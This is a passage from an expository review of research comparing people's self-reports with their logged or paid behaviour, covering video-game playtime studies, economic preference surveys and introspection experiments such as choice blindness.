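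On average, people overestimated their playtime by only 1.6 hours in the first game and 0.5 hours in the second. But individual errors were often much larger, in both directions, with standard deviations of 11.8 and 15.8 hours. The correlation between reported and logged time was about 0.4 in both games. A *Plants vs. Zombies* player who had logged ten hours more than another typically gave an estimate only 3.4 hours higher.

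The logs were also imperfect, because some sessions overlapped and it was not always clear when a session had ended. Even so, faulty logs seem unlikely to explain most of errors this large. Only about 0.2% of the players invited for *Plants vs. Zombies* and under 2% of those invited for *Animal Crossing* took part, and they may be better or worse than others at estimating their playtime.

The choice of measure affected the study's main result. In *Plants vs. Zombies*, players with more hours in the game logs reported slightly higher well-being, but the hours players said they had played were not clearly linked to well-being.

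In the same study, questionnaire answers agreed with each other much more closely than with the logs. Logged time alone accounted for about 1% of the variation in well-being in each game. Adding answers about needs and motives raised this to 29% in *Plants vs. Zombies* and 15% in *Animal Crossing*. Enjoying a game may well matter more than the time spent on it, but these answers came from the same survey as the well-being scores, so someone in a good mood, or someone who tends to give high marks, would have given higher answers to both.

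Hughes tested memory over a much shorter period than two weeks. Fifteen experienced players of *Skyrim*, a fantasy game with a large open world, played for half an hour from their own saved games while Hughes recorded the screen. Straight afterwards, Hughes asked them to describe everything they had done, in as much detail as they could. Hughes then labelled every second of the recordings with an action, such as walking or fighting, and a goal, such as following a quest or exploring.

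The players' accounts covered 71% of the time they had spent on goals but only 31% of the time they had spent on actions. Exploring was among the goals they recalled least, though it took up 15% of the playing time, and they very often recalled reloading the game after dying, which took up about 1%.

If a researcher had asked Ines right after her session what she had done, she might therefore have left out much of her exploring between fights, even if she remembered it. Hughes suggests that people leave out what seems too obvious to mention, such as walking around, because they assume the listener is not interested.

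Recall differed somewhat by method of asking. Players who had talked aloud while playing recalled 39% of the time they spent on actions, compared with 28% and 26% in the other two groups. With five people in each group, that difference may be due to chance.

### Asking during play

Researchers can shorten the delay further by putting the question inside the game. For *An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being* (2023), Vuorre, Magnusson and colleagues worked with the developer of *PowerWash Simulator*, a game about cleaning dirty objects with a jet of water. They released a research version that recorded play and occasionally paused it to ask a question. Over 222 days, 11,080 players gave more than 726,000 answers.

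When a player finished cleaning part of an object, such as a window frame, the game logged the time, her position, whether she was standing or crouching, which nozzle she was using and how much of the level she had completed. Survey questions appeared at most six times an hour and at least five minutes apart, and players answered on a 1,000-point sliding scale.

One of the six questions asked players how far they agreed with the statement "Just now, I was doing the things I really wanted to" in the game. This comes close to asking whether players' actions match their preferences at that moment. The researchers collected 72,529 answers to this question from 5,871 players, with a median of 22 answers each.

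Repeated answers let researchers compare each player with herself. Suppose Ines usually puts the slider at about 900 and Tomas usually puts it at about 500. Ines may be happier with what she is doing, or she may just be more generous with the slider. If her answers fall to 700 whenever she is hunting for the last few patches of dirt in a level, her generosity can't explain the drop, because it affects all her answers. The log would show how close she was to finishing the level when she gave each answer.

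Players report whether they were doing what they wanted to do, but not what that was. An answer of 200 shows that something was wrong, but Ines could have wanted a different level, a better nozzle or a different game. Nearly everything in the game involves cleaning, so it also offers fewer kinds of activity than *Skyrim*, and the logs may contain few actions that would distinguish one goal from another.

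The questions appeared only while people were playing, so players who quit out of boredom were usually not asked about it. Players could skip questions, and they earned a decorative in-game item for every 12 they answered, up to five items. Some may have moved the slider without much thought to get the next reward.

### Is it the player or the game?

Even perfect survey answers and game logs would not show how much of what players do is their own choice. In Hughes's *Skyrim* sessions, players pursued an average of 49 goals in half an hour, counting each return to an earlier goal as a new one. They mostly changed goals when the game presented them with something, such as a cave entrance or an attack by wolves. One player was trying to reach a building in a town when a guard stopped them to demand a bribe, and then another character got in the way.

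The same action also served many goals. Players walked in pursuit of every type of goal, and they fought both to complete quests and because something had attacked them. Hughes concluded that one usually cannot infer a player's goal from her action, or her next action from her goal. Some of this rests on Hughes's own judgement, because Hughes had to assign goals to the stretches of play that players did not mention.

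Changes in a game's design can also affect behaviour without affecting what people say about their motives. Brühlmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Birk and Mandryk with a three-week, game-like self-improvement programme. People who used the version with customisation logged in more often and were less likely to drop out, but they did not report being more motivated.

Watching the same person play two games that reward different behaviour can help separate the player's own tendencies from the effects of the game. *Change is Hard* (Chen, Bisberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,830 people who had each played at least 50 competitive matches of both *League of Legends* and *Teamfight Tactics*. In *Teamfight Tactics*, players build a team from characters offered at random, so they often have to change plans. The researchers expected *League of Legends* to reward specialists and *Teamfight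 Tactics* to reward flexible players, and win rates confirmed both.

They measured flexibility in *League of Legends* by sorting champions into 21 styles of play and calculating what share of her matches each person played in each style. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the share of her most common style and the shares of all 21. This simplifies to

flexibility = 1 − (share of the most common style) + 1/21

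so it depends only on how heavily she relies on her favourite. Someone who divides her matches equally between two styles scores 0.55. So does someone who plays one style half the time and spreads the rest over the other 20, although most people would call her more flexible.

Players who were flexible in one game tended to be flexible in the other. In the researchers' best model of flexibility in *League of Legends*, flexibility in *Teamfight Tactics* was the second most influential predictor, ahead of win rate. In the model of flexibility in *Teamfight Tactics*, flexibility in *League of Legends* ranked fourth and win rate ranked eleventh. The full models explained 22% of the variation in flexibility in *League of Legends* and 46% in *Teamfight Tactics*.

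The highest-ranked players adapted more than others to what their main game rewarded, but only partly. Players picked from the top of the *League of Legends* rankings were slightly less flexible in *Teamfight Tactics* than lower-ranked *League* players, even though flexibility helps there.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that people carry stable tendencies from game to game. The incentives the players resisted were weak, however. In the researchers' model, players at the top of the flexibility scale have a win rate about 0.9 percentage points lower than players at the bottom in *League of Legends*, and 3.5 points higher in *Teamfight Tactics*. Matchmaking keeps win rates close to 50%, so these figures may understate what a player gains by adapting. But few players would notice a difference of one win in a hundred matches, and a stronger incentive might have changed their behaviour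 more.

A stable tendency may also not be a preference. A player may stick to one style in both games because she enjoys it, because she has never learned another, or out of habit. Asking the players whether they would like to play a wider range of styles could have helped Chen and colleagues distinguish those who were content with their usual style from those who felt stuck with it.

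## Self-assessments against paid choices in economic games

Researchers who study commercial games have to accept the incentives the designers built in. Economists can design their own small games, fix the options, and pay people according to what they choose. An *incentivised choice* is a choice in an experiment that has real consequences, usually money, for the person choosing. These experiments are slow and expensive, so economists have looked for short questions that could replace them. Two teams reached very different conclusions about how well the questions work.

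### Three tasks and three questions

To measure attitudes to risk, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016), in *The Preference Survey Module*, gave students a list of 21 choices between a lottery with a 50% chance of €8 and a safe amount, which rose from zero to €8 in steps of €0.40. If Ines takes the lottery when the safe amount is €2.40 or less, and the safe money when it is €2.80 or more, the lottery is worth about €2.60 to her. It pays €4 on average, so she would give up about €1.40 to avoid the risk. But 86 of the 409 students switched more than once in at least one of the two lists they each completed.

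The usual task for measuring altruism is the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a recipient, who has no say. If Ines receives €10 and gives away €3, her score is 30%. Falk and colleagues used a charity as the recipient, but other researchers use another participant.

To measure patience, researchers have people choose between money today and a larger sum later. If Ines prefers €100 today to any sum below €115 in 12 months, she needs about 15% extra to wait a year. Falk and colleagues posted the cash to their students, either on the day of the session or a year later.

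| Preference | Paid choice | Question meant to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A lottery or a safe amount | Are you generally willing to take risks, or do you try to avoid them? |
| Altruism | How much of a sum to give away | How willing are you to share without expecting anything back? |
| Patience | Money today or more money later | Compared with others, how willing are you to give something up today to benefit later? |

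People answer each question on a scale from 0 to 10, which takes a few seconds and costs almost nothing.

### The case for short questions

Falk and colleagues chose these questions by testing 199 candidates against students' paid choices. There were roughly 30 for each of six preferences: the three above, plus trust, returning favours and punishing unfairness. The students came to two sessions a week apart and never answered questions about a preference in the same session as the paid task for it, which made it harder for them to match their answers to their choices.

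For each preference, the researchers then looked for the combination of questions that best predicted the paid choices, and settled on two questions. In most cases one was a self-assessment and the other was a hypothetical version of the paid task. The hypothetical version usually predicted better. For patience it correlated with the paid choices at 0.58, compared with 0.40 for the self-assessment. The gap was smaller for risk (0.41 and 0.35) and almost zero for altruism (0.39 and 0.38).

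To judge whether these figures were high, the researchers had another 44 people do the paid tasks twice, a week apart. They argued that the best predictor of a choice is probably the same person's earlier choice in the same task. The paper describes their figure for risk, 0.35, both as a correlation and as the square of one. If it is the square, the two sessions correlated at 0.59, and the hypothetical question's correlation of 0.41 is fairly high by comparison. If it is the correlation, the hypothetical question predicted paid choices better than earlier paid choices did.

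The benchmark is also too easy because an earlier choice is noisy, and a question without noise could do better. If the task has a reliability of 0.59, the shrinkage formula implies that a perfectly reliable question about the same preference would correlate with choices in the task at √0.59, or about 0.77.

Choosing the best of many questions also tends to overstate how well they predict paid choices. Suppose that 30 questions all had a true correlation of 0.25 with the paid choice. In a sample of about 400 students, chance would typically shift each measured correlation by about 0.05, and the highest of the 30 could easily reach 0.35. Falk and colleagues checked for this with a separate group of 80 students. The correlation between predicted and actual choices held up for patience, at 0.59, but fell from 0.41 to 0.29 for risk and from 0.67 to 0.26 for trust.

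### The same questions in larger samples

*Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation* (Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight datasets with more than 13,000 observations. The datasets included students, online workers and representative samples of American adults. The self-assessment questions came from an early draft of Falk and colleagues' paper.

To correct for noise, the researchers used a sample of 1,950 Americans who answered each question and did each task twice in one survey. If a person's errors on the two occasions are unrelated, whatever the two answers have in common is not noise. The table compares the correlations between self-assessments and paid choices in the original student data, in the combined American samples and in this smaller group after correction.

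| Preference | German students | 4,950 Americans, uncorrected | 1,950 of them, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Impatience | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Altruism | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Trust | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Returning favours | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Punishing unfairness | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The last two columns cover different groups, so not all of the difference between them comes from the correction. For risk, Chapman and colleagues also give both figures for the same 1,950 people, and the correction raises the correlation only from 0.12 to 0.13. Noise matters more for altruism. The reliabilities they report for a single answer and a single task are 0.73 and 0.56, so a true correlation of 0.32 would be measured as about 0.20.

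The result for impatience is weaker evidence against Falk and colleagues than it seems. Chapman and colleagues asked people whether they tend to postpone things they would be better off doing right away. That question is closer to procrastination than to waiting for a larger payment, and it is not the one in Falk and colleagues' final module. It also predicted paid choices poorly among the German students.

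Chapman and colleagues also tested only the self-assessments, not the hypothetical choices that make up the other half of the module. They suggest that such choices may be a good alternative where researchers can't pay people. The two teams therefore disagree more about the self-assessments than about the module as a whole. The self-assessments matter in practice because the Global Preference Survey, a large international study based on the module, uses them alone to measure trust and the willingness to punish.

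### Answers that track the wrong task

A self-assessment of risk should correlate more strongly with choices about risk than with choices about anything else. After correcting for noise, Chapman and colleagues found that its correlation was 0.13 with the lottery task and 0.19 with giving in the dictator game. In four of the six areas, the self-assessment correlated most strongly with a task meant to measure something else.

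Some of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The standard errors are about 0.035, so 0.19 is not clearly higher than 0.13. The difference is clearer for the impatience question, which has a correlation of −0.03 with its own task and 0.12 with the trust task.

The tasks may also be part of the problem. In the trust task, one player decides how much money to send to another, who can then send some back. Giving in the dictator game and sending money in the trust task had a corrected correlation of 1.02, which is possible because an estimate can exceed 1 even though a true correlation can't. In this sample, the two tasks ranked people in practically the same order. So when answers to the trust question correlate slightly better with the dictator game than with the trust task, the mistake may be treating the two tasks as measures of different things.

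Supporters of self-assessments also argue that they are easy to understand. To test this, Chapman and colleagues counted how often people chose 0, 5 or 10, which may be a sign that they were rounding because they found the scale difficult. About 30% of the Americans' answers to the trust question were one of these numbers, as were 40% in the Global Preference Survey. These percentages prove little, since 27% of answers would be 0, 5 or 10 if they were spread evenly over the 11 options. Americans in the bottom third on a short reasoning test chose these numbers more often than others did, and students chose them less often, which is stronger evidence that difficulty played a part.

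Paid choices have a similar problem. In lists of choices about risk, 41% of people with low scores on the reasoning test gave answers of this kind, compared with 31% in the middle group and 30% in the top group. This is a reason to doubt that self-assessments are simpler than paid tasks, but not to think they are worse.

### Why a high correlation may not be enough

Chapman and colleagues also object to choosing questions by their correlation with paid choices. Researchers usually want to know how a preference relates to something else, such as income. A question can correlate strongly with the paid choice and still produce a wrong estimate of that relationship.

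Let *a* be the correlation between the question and the paid choice, and *b* the correlation between the paid choice and income. The correlation between the question and income can then lie anywhere in the range

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.22, the range runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so richer people could take more risks in the paid task but describe themselves as more cautious. If *a* is only 0.32, as for risk among the German students, the range runs from about −0.85 to almost 1, which rules out very little.

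These are the extremes. If everything else that affects people's answers is unrelated to income, the correlation is *ab*, which has the right sign but is too small. Researchers can check whether that assumption is plausible. Chapman and colleagues found that American men rated their willingness to take risks 0.34 standard deviations higher than women did, after allowing for age, education, income and some other differences. If the question were just a noisy version of the lottery task, the gap should disappear between men and women who made the same lottery choices, but it was 0.35. Allowing for all six paid tasks reduced it only to 0.33.

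So the self-assessment reflects something the paid tasks miss. It could be a bias, if men like to think of themselves as daring, or a real difference in attitudes to physical danger or changing jobs, which a lottery for a few euros measures poorly.

Falk and colleagues had already defended self-assessments on similar grounds, arguing that questions with explicit sums of money may predict financial decisions better, while a general question can predict behaviour in many parts of life, from self-employment to smoking. Chapman and colleagues found that smokers and heavy drinkers rated themselves as more willing to take risks, but so did people who exercised or ate five portions of fruit and vegetables a day, which is harder to explain as a taste for risk.

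In the module's published version, Falk and colleagues accept that hypothetical questions can add measurement error. In *Limited Self-knowledge and Survey Response Behavior*, Falk, Henkel and colleagues (2025) present a way to estimate how precisely each person knows her own characteristics. Neither point establishes which measure is wrong when an answer and a paid choice disagree. Both teams treat the paid choice as the standard, but that choice is also only an estimate of what a person wants.

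### How much can noise explain?

Weak correlations between questionnaires and tasks are common outside this dispute too. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking over a full day. Some measures came from questionnaires about attitudes, some from questions about how often people smoked, gambled or did other risky things, and nine from tasks such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon. The average correlation between the attitude questionnaires and the tasks was only 0.06.

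That average includes many pairs nobody would expect to agree closely, such as a question about health risks and a choice between lotteries. But the tasks also agreed poorly with each other, at 0.08 on average, compared with 0.20 for the attitude questionnaires. When the researchers ranked people on every task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages looked almost the same as if the rankings had been random.

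Studies of self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour for the sake of longer-term goals, have produced similar results. In one study, 522 people completed 23 questionnaires and 37 tasks. The correlations between questionnaires and tasks averaged 0.049, ignoring whether they were positive or negative. If the questionnaires and tasks were unrelated, chance would still produce an average of about 0.035 in a group of this size.

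*Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) gives two explanations. The first is that, as mentioned earlier, tasks designed to affect everyone alike are unreliable. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a word, and nearly everyone is slower when the word "green" appears in red. Reliability is the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If both variances are 4, reliability is 0.5. If people respond more alike and the variance between them falls to 1, reliability falls to 0.2, although the task is no noisier.

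This applies better to the Stroop task than to lotteries or dictator games, which economists did not design to make everyone behave alike. But risk tasks are still unreliable. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from 579,114 people and estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for questionnaires about attitudes to risk and 0.25 for tasks.

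With those reliabilities, the shrinkage formula reduces a perfect correlation between attitudes and behaviour to √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39. The observed correlations are much lower. Frey and colleagues' average of 0.06 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.15. Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of around 0.1 or less between different types of measure, and correcting 0.1 in the same way gives about 0.26.

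| Correlation | Observed | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues' average | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Upper end of Bagaïni and colleagues' averages | about 0.1 | 0.26 |
| If attitudes and behaviour matched perfectly | 0.39 | 1 |

Noise therefore reduces the correlation by more than half, but the corrected correlation is still weak. The correction is much larger than the one Chapman and colleagues made for risk because they repeated their measures within one survey, which detects careless answers but not changes from one month to the next. With Bagaïni and colleagues' reliabilities, the correlation of 0.10 for risk among the 4,950 Americans would rise to about 0.26 instead of 0.13.

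Bagaïni and colleagues also tested the noise explanation more directly by examining which pairs of measures agree best. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in the correlations. Sharing a measure type explained 7.5%, and concerning the same part of life, such as investment or health, explained 11.2%. Type and reliability overlap because tasks are the less reliable type, so the analysis may understate how much reliability explains.

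Another way to deal with noise is to combine many tasks. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, had 522 people do 37 tasks and condensed 129 scores from the tasks into five broader ones. When 150 of the participants repeated everything within four months, the broader scores were highly reliable, and more reliable than the individual scores behind them. So tasks can measure stable differences between people.

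Better reliability did not make the tasks much more useful for prediction. Task scores barely predicted the real-world outcomes that Eisenberg and colleagues studied, while questionnaire scores predicted them modestly. The comparison favoured questionnaires because the outcomes were also self-reported, so anyone who likes to appear disciplined could do so in both. *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study* points out that tasks depend less on introspection and the wish to look good.

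Combining measures also makes questionnaires more reliable. Frey and colleagues extracted a general score for risk preference, based mainly on what people said about themselves. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that the score had a test-retest reliability of 0.85 among 109 people tested again six months later.

Dang and colleagues' other explanation is that questionnaires and tasks involve different processes. In a task, people face one unusual, tightly controlled situation and are often asked to do their best, whereas in a questionnaire they report their usual behaviour. They cite a study in which people with manipulative, callous or self-centred personalities reported less empathy than others but did no worse on reliable tests of it. These people may be able to recognise what others feel but seldom care to, in which case both the questionnaire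 and the test are accurate.

Lotteries and dictator games have no best performance in this sense, but they differ from everyday life in other ways. Ines may give generously to friends but keep all €10 when the recipient is an anonymous stranger in an experiment. Her answer about sharing and her choice in the game would then be about different situations, and measuring both more reliably would not make them agree.

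### When the question is about the same game

Asking people about the game they are playing removes this difference. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games in which two players each choose one of three moves, and asked them how likely they thought each of their opponent's moves was. This measures beliefs rather than preferences, but if a player wants as many points as possible, her beliefs imply which move she should choose.

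Suppose Ines faces the following game and thinks her opponent will play Left with probability 50%, Centre with 30% and Right with 20%.

| Ines's move | Left | Centre | Right | Points she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 60 | 20 | 30 | 42 |
| Middle | 30 | 50 | 40 | 38 |
| Bottom | 20 | 30 | 70 | 33 |

Top is her best move. If she plays Middle, her move does not fit her stated belief.

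*Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) reports that moves in the experiment fitted players' stated beliefs 52% of the time, or 59% when players stated their beliefs before moving. Choosing at random would give 33%. The 52% result could arise if only 28% of moves followed the stated belief and the rest were random.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggest that players see the game differently when they state beliefs than when they choose moves. Players seem to think harder about the opponent's payoffs when stating beliefs. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that moves and stated beliefs were consistent, even with a statistical model that allowed for noise in both.

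The gap is not always so large. In *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, Rey-Biel used a different set of ten games with three moves each and found that 67% of moves fitted the player's belief. Wolff and Folli list results from other studies that range from 56% to 89%. The 89% figure comes from games with only two moves, where choosing at random would give 50%.

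A move that doesn't fit a player's belief is not necessarily a mistake. Middle guarantees Ines at least 30 points, while Top could leave her with 20. If she dislikes risk, she may choose Middle even though its average is slightly lower. Another player might choose a move because it leaves more for her opponent. Researchers who count these moves as inconsistent assume that players care only about their own average points.

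Wolff and Folli's own experiment leaves much less room for such explanations. In each of 24 rounds, 55 people chose one of four boxes and could win €7 if their box differed from the one a randomly selected participant had chosen in an earlier experiment. The only possible results were €7 and nothing, so attitudes to risk should not have mattered. The earlier choice was already recorded, so players had no opponent to help. Anyone who wanted the money should have picked the box she thought the other person was least likely to have chosen. People did so about 68% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

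Seeing more of the earlier choices made no difference, on average, to how consistent people were, though the researchers had expected it to make them more consistent. They suggest this is because people often have no single belief to report. On this account, a player has a range of plausible estimates and draws one whenever she needs it, once to choose a box and again to answer the question. Information that contradicts her first impression can make her less certain, so her estimates vary more.

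In a simplified case with two boxes, 70% of Ines's possible estimates favour one box and 30% favour the other. If her move and her answer each rely on an independent draw from those estimates, they will agree in 58% of rounds (0.7² + 0.3²) and disagree in 42%, even though she wants the money and reports her estimate honestly each time.

To test this, Wolff and Folli asked some participants for their estimates twice, seven seconds apart, without showing them anything new in between. The two estimates often differed.

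## Experiments on how well people know their own choices

Psychologists have also had people make choices and then asked them what influenced those choices. The best-known of these experiments suggest that people have little idea, but newer ones, which follow each person through many choices, suggest that people often know quite a lot.

### Stockings and swinging cords

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

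They also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together the ends of two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution to find was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier wandered past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found didn't help. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

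Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would, rather than by observing its actual causes. A shopper knows that people like stockings for their knit or sheerness, so she gives one of those as her reason. She will be right whenever the plausible cause is also the real one, so to show that she has observed her own thinking, she has to be more accurate than an outsider.

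Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran such a test. Participants read a job application in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. They rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who had not read the application guessed how each fact would affect the ratings. For intelligence, the participants' answers correlated with the real effects at 0.94, and the observers' guesses at 0.98. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers' guesses were about as inaccurate.

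Each of these correlations rests on five facts, so the low ones are very imprecise. Each participant also read only one version of the application, so the researchers could measure a fact's effect on the group but not on any individual. If the spilled coffee made the applicant more likeable to half the participants and less likeable to the rest, its average effect would be zero, and everyone who correctly reported an effect would seem wrong.

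A person's explanation of a choice can also be true but incomplete. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as naming a detergent, where the expected answer was Tide. The pairs doubled the share who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20% on average. When explaining their answers, students almost never mentioned the pairs and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway, and their reasons may have been correct. For the others, the word pair may have worked only because Tide was already familiar. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

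Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look foolish.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects instead that the stockings experiment confuses the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the pairs and thought the last one felt softest, without knowing that its position made it seem softer. Her introspection would be accurate, but a researcher who wanted to predict her next choice would still need to know about the effect of position.

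### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) write that research comparing participants with observers had reached a stalemate, partly because nobody could say what a genuine introspective report would look like. They therefore collected explanations that could not be genuine.

In an experiment published in 2005, researchers showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the faces, then asked participants why they had chosen the face now in front of them. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. In a follow-up, 80 people had four seconds to make each choice and detected 27.5% of the swaps.

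The researchers then compared the wording of 228 explanations of real choices with that of 163 explanations people gave after failing to notice a swap. They found very few differences. One participant praised the big, beautiful eyes of a face they had rejected.

The confidence and detail of an explanation are therefore weak evidence that it is true. These results do not show that people also invent reasons for their real choices, since someone who did choose a face for its eyes might give the same explanation. Participants were also looking at the swapped face when they answered, so they may only have described what was attractive about it.

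The result is still a warning for researchers who show players a recording of their play and ask them to explain it. If the recording wrongly showed Ines attacking a city she had spared, she might sincerely explain why she attacked it.

### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), asked people about a series of choices instead of one. Each participant made 100 choices between two options described in a table of nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third study the options were real films, with ratings for qualities such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

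The researchers described each person's priorities with attribute weights, like the leaders' flavors in *Civilization IV*. Suppose Ines gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives

home A: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.56

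home B: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.62

so she should choose B. If she gave size and kitchen equal weight, she would choose A.

People also simplify such decisions. Ines might give equal weight to every attribute she considers, or base her decision on a single attribute. She might also note only which home is larger, not how much larger. Three ways of setting weights and two ways of comparing the homes give six possible methods. For each participant, the researchers estimated which weights and method best explained the 100 choices. They first checked that their procedure could find the correct weights and method for simulated decision-makers.

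After the last choice, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used each shortcut. The instructions had told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it.

The researchers measured each person's accuracy by correlating the weights she reported for the nine attributes with the weights estimated from her choices. The average correlations were high.

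| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation, everyone | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Correct about the whole method (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. Someone who decides on size alone gets a perfect score just by naming size, but leaving out everyone who used a single attribute lowers the averages only slightly. People were also accurate about more than which attributes to ignore. When the researchers counted only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the average correlations were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

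The figures for films may be lower partly because real films with good plots often have good dialogue too, which makes it harder to tell from someone's choices which of the two she cares about. The researchers could vary the attributes of imaginary homes freely.

People knew less about their method of choosing than about the weights they gave each factor. Those who had used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who had not, but most people described at least one part of their method incorrectly. Similarly, a player might know that she cares about gold and culture but not whether she weighs one against the other or picks whichever building is better on more counts.

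These correlations compare the attributes within one person's choices, whereas the correlations of about 0.1 between questionnaires and tasks compare people with each other. If nearly everyone cares more about size than kitchens, a participant could score well by describing the average person. The researchers therefore also ran an analysis that allowed each attribute its own typical level, so that describing the average person would not be enough. The standardised slopes were 0.65, 0.74 and 0.52 for all participants, and 0.44, 0.58 and 0.43 without those who used a single attribute. People therefore seem to know something about how their own priorities differ from other people's.

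### Could an observer have done as well?

Morris and colleagues then ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They matched new participants with people from the first home study and the film study, showed them all of the other person's choices, and asked them to report that person's weights and method. Unlike the original participants, the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

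The observers still did worse than the people who had made the choices. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes, compared with 0.80 for the choosers, and about 0.32 for films, compared with 0.57. The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to report the whole method correctly.

The observers had enough evidence about the choices, since they saw the same 100 decisions that the researchers used to estimate the weights. But few people can work out nine weights by reading a long list of choices. The original participants should have had the same difficulty if they had relied on remembering and interpreting their own choices. They probably knew something else, such as what they had been thinking about when they chose.

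They may also have relied on general knowledge of themselves. If Ines has always hated small homes, she can report that size mattered without observing anything about her last 100 choices. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole advantage. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers demographically similar to the person they judged did no better than other observers. The researchers acknowledge that neither finding rules the explanation out. For example, someone who has rented only one home may still know that she hated how small it was.

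For a researcher who only wants to know what a player values, the accuracy of the player's self-knowledge is more important than its source. The source becomes more important when the player is behaving unusually, because an answer based on her long experience of herself will be wrong about a session in which she tries something new.

Specialists underestimated the average correlation in the home studies. The researchers described the studies to 147 people working in decision science, most of them academics or graduate students, and asked them to predict it. Their mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average of 0.32. The specialists also predicted the share of people who would describe their method correctly, and their average of 36% was almost exactly right.

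### Why earlier studies found less self-knowledge

Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review of earlier studies that compared reported and estimated weights. Most of these studies asked clinical psychologists to diagnose patients or stockbrokers to assess shares. The review concluded that self-insight was poor, but Nisbett and Wilson were struck that nearly all the studies found at least some agreement. They attributed this agreement to training, since a stockbroker can recite the rules she learned without observing how she applies them. That explanation fits less well with ordinary people choosing homes.

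Morris and colleagues argue that earlier studies of choices based on personal values understated self-knowledge by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. In their own studies, only 40% of people chose that way.

Suppose Ines gives equal weight to size, kitchen and garden, and chooses the home that is better on more of them. Home A is slightly larger and has a slightly better kitchen, while home B has a far better garden. She chooses A because it is better on two of the three. A researcher who assumes she considers how large each difference is will conclude that the garden hardly matters to her. If she correctly reports that all three matter equally, he will count her answer as wrong. Over many varied choices these errors partly cancel out, but they still make the estimated weights less precise.

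A similar problem arises when more is not always better. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, give the example of a buyer who wants a home that is neither too small nor too large. If the analysis allows only for a preference for larger or smaller homes, her dislikes of the two extremes can cancel each other out, and the analysis can give size a weight near zero even if size decides most of her choices.

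Morris and colleagues note that most earlier studies also differed in using small groups of students and choices without real consequences. So the assumption about method is a good reason to distrust the old estimates, but it may not account for the whole difference.

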